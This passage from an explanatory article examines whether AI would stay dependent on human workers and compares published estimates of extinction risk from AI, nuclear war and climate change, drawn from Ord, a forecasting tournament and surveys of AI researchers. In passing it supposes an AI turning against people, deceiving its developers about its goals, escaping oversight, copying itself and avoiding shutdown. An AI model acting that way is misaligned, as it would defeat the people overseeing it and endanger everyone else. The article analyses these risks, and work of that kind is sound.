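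Raw materials are less likely to be the limit. Binder finds that even much more expensive ore would slow growth very little, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years.

Governments could also ban the robots. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because a country that allowed them would soon be much richer and better armed than its neighbors. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much. Shulman expects the same rivalry to make governments automate their armies.

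### Whether the limit would last

Nothing known in physics or engineering requires humans to run mines or chip factories, so AI's dependence on people is probably temporary. It could still last a long time. Nobody can estimate well how long it would take to develop capable robots, and building enough of them would then take somewhere between a few years and several decades. An AI that acted against people during that time would risk destroying itself.

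Fast economic growth would not prove that AI no longer depended on human workers. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. But an AI with an economy 20 times as large as today's would still need to keep some people alive if even one essential task at its power stations or chip factories required them.

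An AI's material dependence on people might prevent human extinction without keeping many people alive. An AI that needed 200,000 specialists would have a reason to protect them and the farmers and doctors who supported them, but that reason would not extend to the other 8 billion people. The species would survive even if only the specialists did, although they would have no control over their future.

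People could also choose to keep AI dependent on them, for instance by having humans make spare parts or supply fuel for data centers. Companies would be tempted to automate those jobs too, since human labor would be the most expensive part of the process.

Researchers could tell a delay from a lasting limit by measuring how many hours of human work go into one robot and one advanced chip, from the mine to the finished product, including the power it uses. If the hours kept falling towards zero as AI improved, the limit would be disappearing. If AI had been able to do nearly every remote job for ten years and the hours had stopped falling well above zero, there would probably be some essential work that machines could not take over. Counts of installed robots cannot show this, because they leave out the people who build and repair them. The strongest evidence that the limit had gone would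 be a group of mines, power stations and factories that made all its own replacement parts, including chips, and ran for several years with nobody inside.

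## What forecasters and experts estimate

No AI has ever taken over a country or run an economy without people, so every published estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is a judgment, not a calculation from past cases. Ord gave estimates for AI, nuclear war and climate change in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought experts together with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, but only about AI.

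| Who gave the estimate | Date | Horizon | Outcome counted | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | By 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 0.074% | No figure |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | By 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.55% | No figure |
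| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | By 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 4% | No figure |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | By 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 8% | No figure |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Next 100 years | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | No figure | No figure |
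| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | No limit | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% | No figure | No figure |

All the figures except Ord's are medians. Those in the AI column range from 0.38% to 12%, but much of that spread comes from differences in the outcomes being estimated, which range from the death of nearly everyone to a future in which everyone is alive but powerless.

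### What Ord's figures count

Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is his estimate of an existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which people live on permanently under an AI's control, though people often quote it as the chance that AI kills everyone. His 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war likewise includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover. If, hypothetically, half of the AI catastrophes left people alive, his estimate for extinction from AI would be 5%.

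Ord says his estimates are right only to an order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If his estimate for AI were three times too high and his estimate for nuclear war three times too low, the risks would be about 3.3% and 0.3%, so AI would still rank higher. In a 2024 update, he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not publish new numbers.

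### The tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, joined mixed teams, and read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the organizers offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

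Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for the long-range questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer. This method, called *reciprocal scoring*, gives participants a reason to think carefully, but forecasters who share a mistake will score well for predicting it.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did not converge. The organizers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to similar answers. On extinction from AI, the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Only 29 AI experts answered that question, so inviting a few different people could have changed their median noticeably.

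Many participants who gave low numbers argued, much as RAND later did, that it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone because people live in so many remote places. Their forecasts show how much this argument affected each threat. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of a catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how often they thought a catastrophe would leave almost nobody alive:

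| Group and threat | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Experts, nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |

The shares are approximate because the person with a group's median estimate on one question may not have the median estimate on the other. Also, an extinction slow enough that fewer than 10% of people died in any five-year period would not count as a catastrophe here.

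Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Both superforecasters and experts thought an AI catastrophe would be much harder to survive than a nuclear one. The argument about remote places lowered their estimates of extinction risk from both, but far more for nuclear war.

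### Why skeptics and worried experts disagree

The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years.

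The participants spent weeks reading and discussing one another's arguments, but neither group changed its views much. The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had misunderstood each other or had not tried hard enough. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change participants' minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

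The skeptics and the worried group seem to disagree mostly about the more distant future. Skeptics expected change to be slower and wanted very strong evidence before believing that a species as widespread as ours could disappear within a lifetime. The worried group thought that building minds more capable than human ones was dangerous by default.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the skeptics evidently believed that AI could go badly wrong but did not expect it to destroy humanity by 2100.

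### What AI researchers answer, and how the wording matters

AI Impacts has asked a much larger group. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers completed after publishing in one of six leading venues. Those who reached the questions about extinction received one of three versions at random. Each asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the horizon differed:

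| Cause and horizon in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the median in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first, but it is twice as high. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. This is likely because people find an outcome easier to imagine, and so more probable, when the question names a cause.

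The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. For the first question, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, so a newspaper could correctly report either figure.

The latest edition came out in September 2026, but the researchers collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they invited 19,874 people, 2,052 replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

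The doubling of the median overstates the change. Respondents favor round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or above. In 2023, between 41% and 51% gave such an answer, depending on the wording. In the new survey, 51% did across all three wordings, and 26% of respondents answered at least 25%.

Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He thinks outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that this field "can't agree on anything".

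Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argues that the question's framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that randomly assigning different versions of the question shows whether the wording matters, and that every respondent also answered a separate question about extremely bad outcomes. In 2023 the median answer to that question was also 5%.

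The reply shows that the result holds under small changes of wording. But all of these questions mention extinction and ask for a percentage, which may affect the answers much more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the graduates had seen the odds of some rare events for comparison. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, because they are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

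*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the same question. Their 10% estimate matches the median in the latest survey but doesn't independently confirm it, because the models learned from human writing that includes earlier surveys and years of argument about them.

### Multiplying the ways in which survival could fail

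Asking for a single percentage hides the reasoning behind it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, split the question into four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
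- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

**chance of destruction = chance that technical plateau fails × chance that cultural plateau fails × chance that alignment fails × chance that oversight fails**

Each route's chance of success applies only if the earlier routes have failed. In one of their examples, an "alignment fan" gives technical barriers a 10% chance, a ban 20%, good goals 50% and oversight 40%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, technical barriers work in 100, leaving 900. A ban works in a fifth of those, leaving 720. Good goals work in half of those, leaving 360, and oversight works in 40% of those. Humanity is destroyed in the remaining 216 futures, a 21.6% chance.

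Cappelen and colleagues run the same calculation for other imaginary people:

| Viewpoint | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
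| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each route. These differences multiply, so their estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. This helps explain how sensible people can give such different numbers.

Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. They suppose an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful, which leaves a 20% chance that it does. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, alignment or oversight would have to succeed in more than 75% of those remaining cases, because 20% × 25% = 5%. Expecting that much success requires high confidence in methods nobody has tried on such a system.

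The method shows which assumptions an estimate rests on, but the person using it has to choose them. The estimate also depends on how finely that person divides the routes. If the moderate optimist found a fifth route with a 50% chance, the risk would halve to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that other routes could exist, though they doubt that adding them would justify strong optimism. The conditional chances are also hard to judge, because an AI that had deceived its developers about its goals would probably be good at escaping oversight.

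Their paper also defines "destroyed" broadly, to include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices, over a period of a few thousand years. None of the four routes concerns people who survive in remote places. Converting the result into a chance of extinction would require multiplying it by a fifth factor, the chance that such destruction leaves nobody alive. If that chance were one in four, the alignment fan's 21.6% would become 5.4%.

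### How much weight the numbers can bear

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support these percentages and that a figure like 10% makes a claim sound scientific. Some people who give such figures largely agree. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton calls a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it". A probability can still usefully express how strongly someone believes something, and governments have to act on some view of the risk, even if they decide to ignore it. But Hinton's 10%, unlike a weather forecaster's, has not been tested against thousands of past forecasts.

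#### Track record

Some of the tournament's questions were about the near future, so its forecasts can be partly tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to prefer either the 0.38% or the 3% estimate.

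A good score may not have required much insight into upheavals, either. Simple rules did well, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued. Someone who always expects little to change will do well on such questions but will miss an upheaval. However, the tournament's medians were considerably more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, which is a reason to give group figures more weight than any one researcher's number.

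#### Mistakes about AI progress

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. In the 2022 survey, they put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. That date moved to 2047 a year later, and to 2042 in the latest edition.

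How much this should raise a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk depends on the reasons for the estimate. Forecasters who gave a low number because they thought powerful AI was a century away should now give a higher one. But the result of a mathematics contest isn't evidence about whether remote islanders would survive, so it doesn't weaken a low estimate made for that reason.

The dates also depend on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, the latest answer was 2098, a 56-year difference between two questions that mean almost the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

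#### Who answers

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied to its latest survey, down from 15% in 2023. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would be too high. But Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. So the results could be too high or too low. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

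Groups that choose to discuss the subject give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked nearly the same question as the AI researchers, gave an average answer of 50.5% before the event began. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

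In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio mentions, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This gives a very different impression from the probability estimates, but the two are compatible because someone can think there is a 10% chance of disaster one day and still worry more about misinformation this year.

#### Different outcomes, dates and conditions

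Individual estimates are the hardest to compare because some have no date and others depend on specific conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50% but gives no date. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Someone who shared Williams's view but expected strict regulation could give a far lower overall figure. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high for a risk people are taking. The article gives no date for his estimate.

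Low estimates can also depend on assumptions. One of Hanania's readers suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict AI. Such a forecast would not be an argument against regulation, because it already assumes that governments will regulate.

Some widely reported figures are not about extinction. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that 272 experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. The survey counted mass casualties or losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

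### What the ranking depends on

Ord and both tournament groups rank AI above nuclear war as an extinction or existential risk, but they disagree about how large the risk from AI is. Ord estimates it at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, and the tournament groups estimate it at about five times. Their agreement is some evidence for the ranking, but the three estimates are not independent, because tournament participants could read *The Precipice* and one another's arguments.

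The tournament's ranking of AI above nuclear war depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is to leave almost nobody alive. Superforecasters put that chance at 18%, and would have rated the two extinction risks equal if they had put it at about 3.5%. Experts put it at 25%, and would have had to lower it to 4.6%. Anyone who thinks scattered people would nearly always outlast a hostile AI could therefore accept every other number and still rank nuclear war higher. But a reader who trusts the famine models might think 2% or 7% is too high for the chance that a nuclear war would leave so few alive, which would widen the gap.

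Among the very low estimates, neither AI nor nuclear war clearly ranks as the greater threat. The skeptics in the 2023 study put the risk from AI at 0.12%, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. That is close to the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear war.

The table's only estimate for climate change is Ord's. AI Impacts did not ask about it, and the tournament had no question on extinction from warming. The claim that AI is a greater extinction risk than climate change is therefore based on the physical evidence about habitable land and a few individual judgments, not on a median forecast.

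Which risk is greater can also depend on the time horizon. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. If their nuclear risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, it would be about 0.008% by 2030 and 0.027% by 2050. Nuclear war would then be the greater risk for the rest of this decade, the two would be about equal in 2050, and AI would be the greater risk only after that. The AI experts expected the change much sooner, with a 1.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2050. All of these forecasts date from 2022, and someone who now expects powerful AI ten or twenty years earlier than they did then would also expect AI to become the greater risk sooner.
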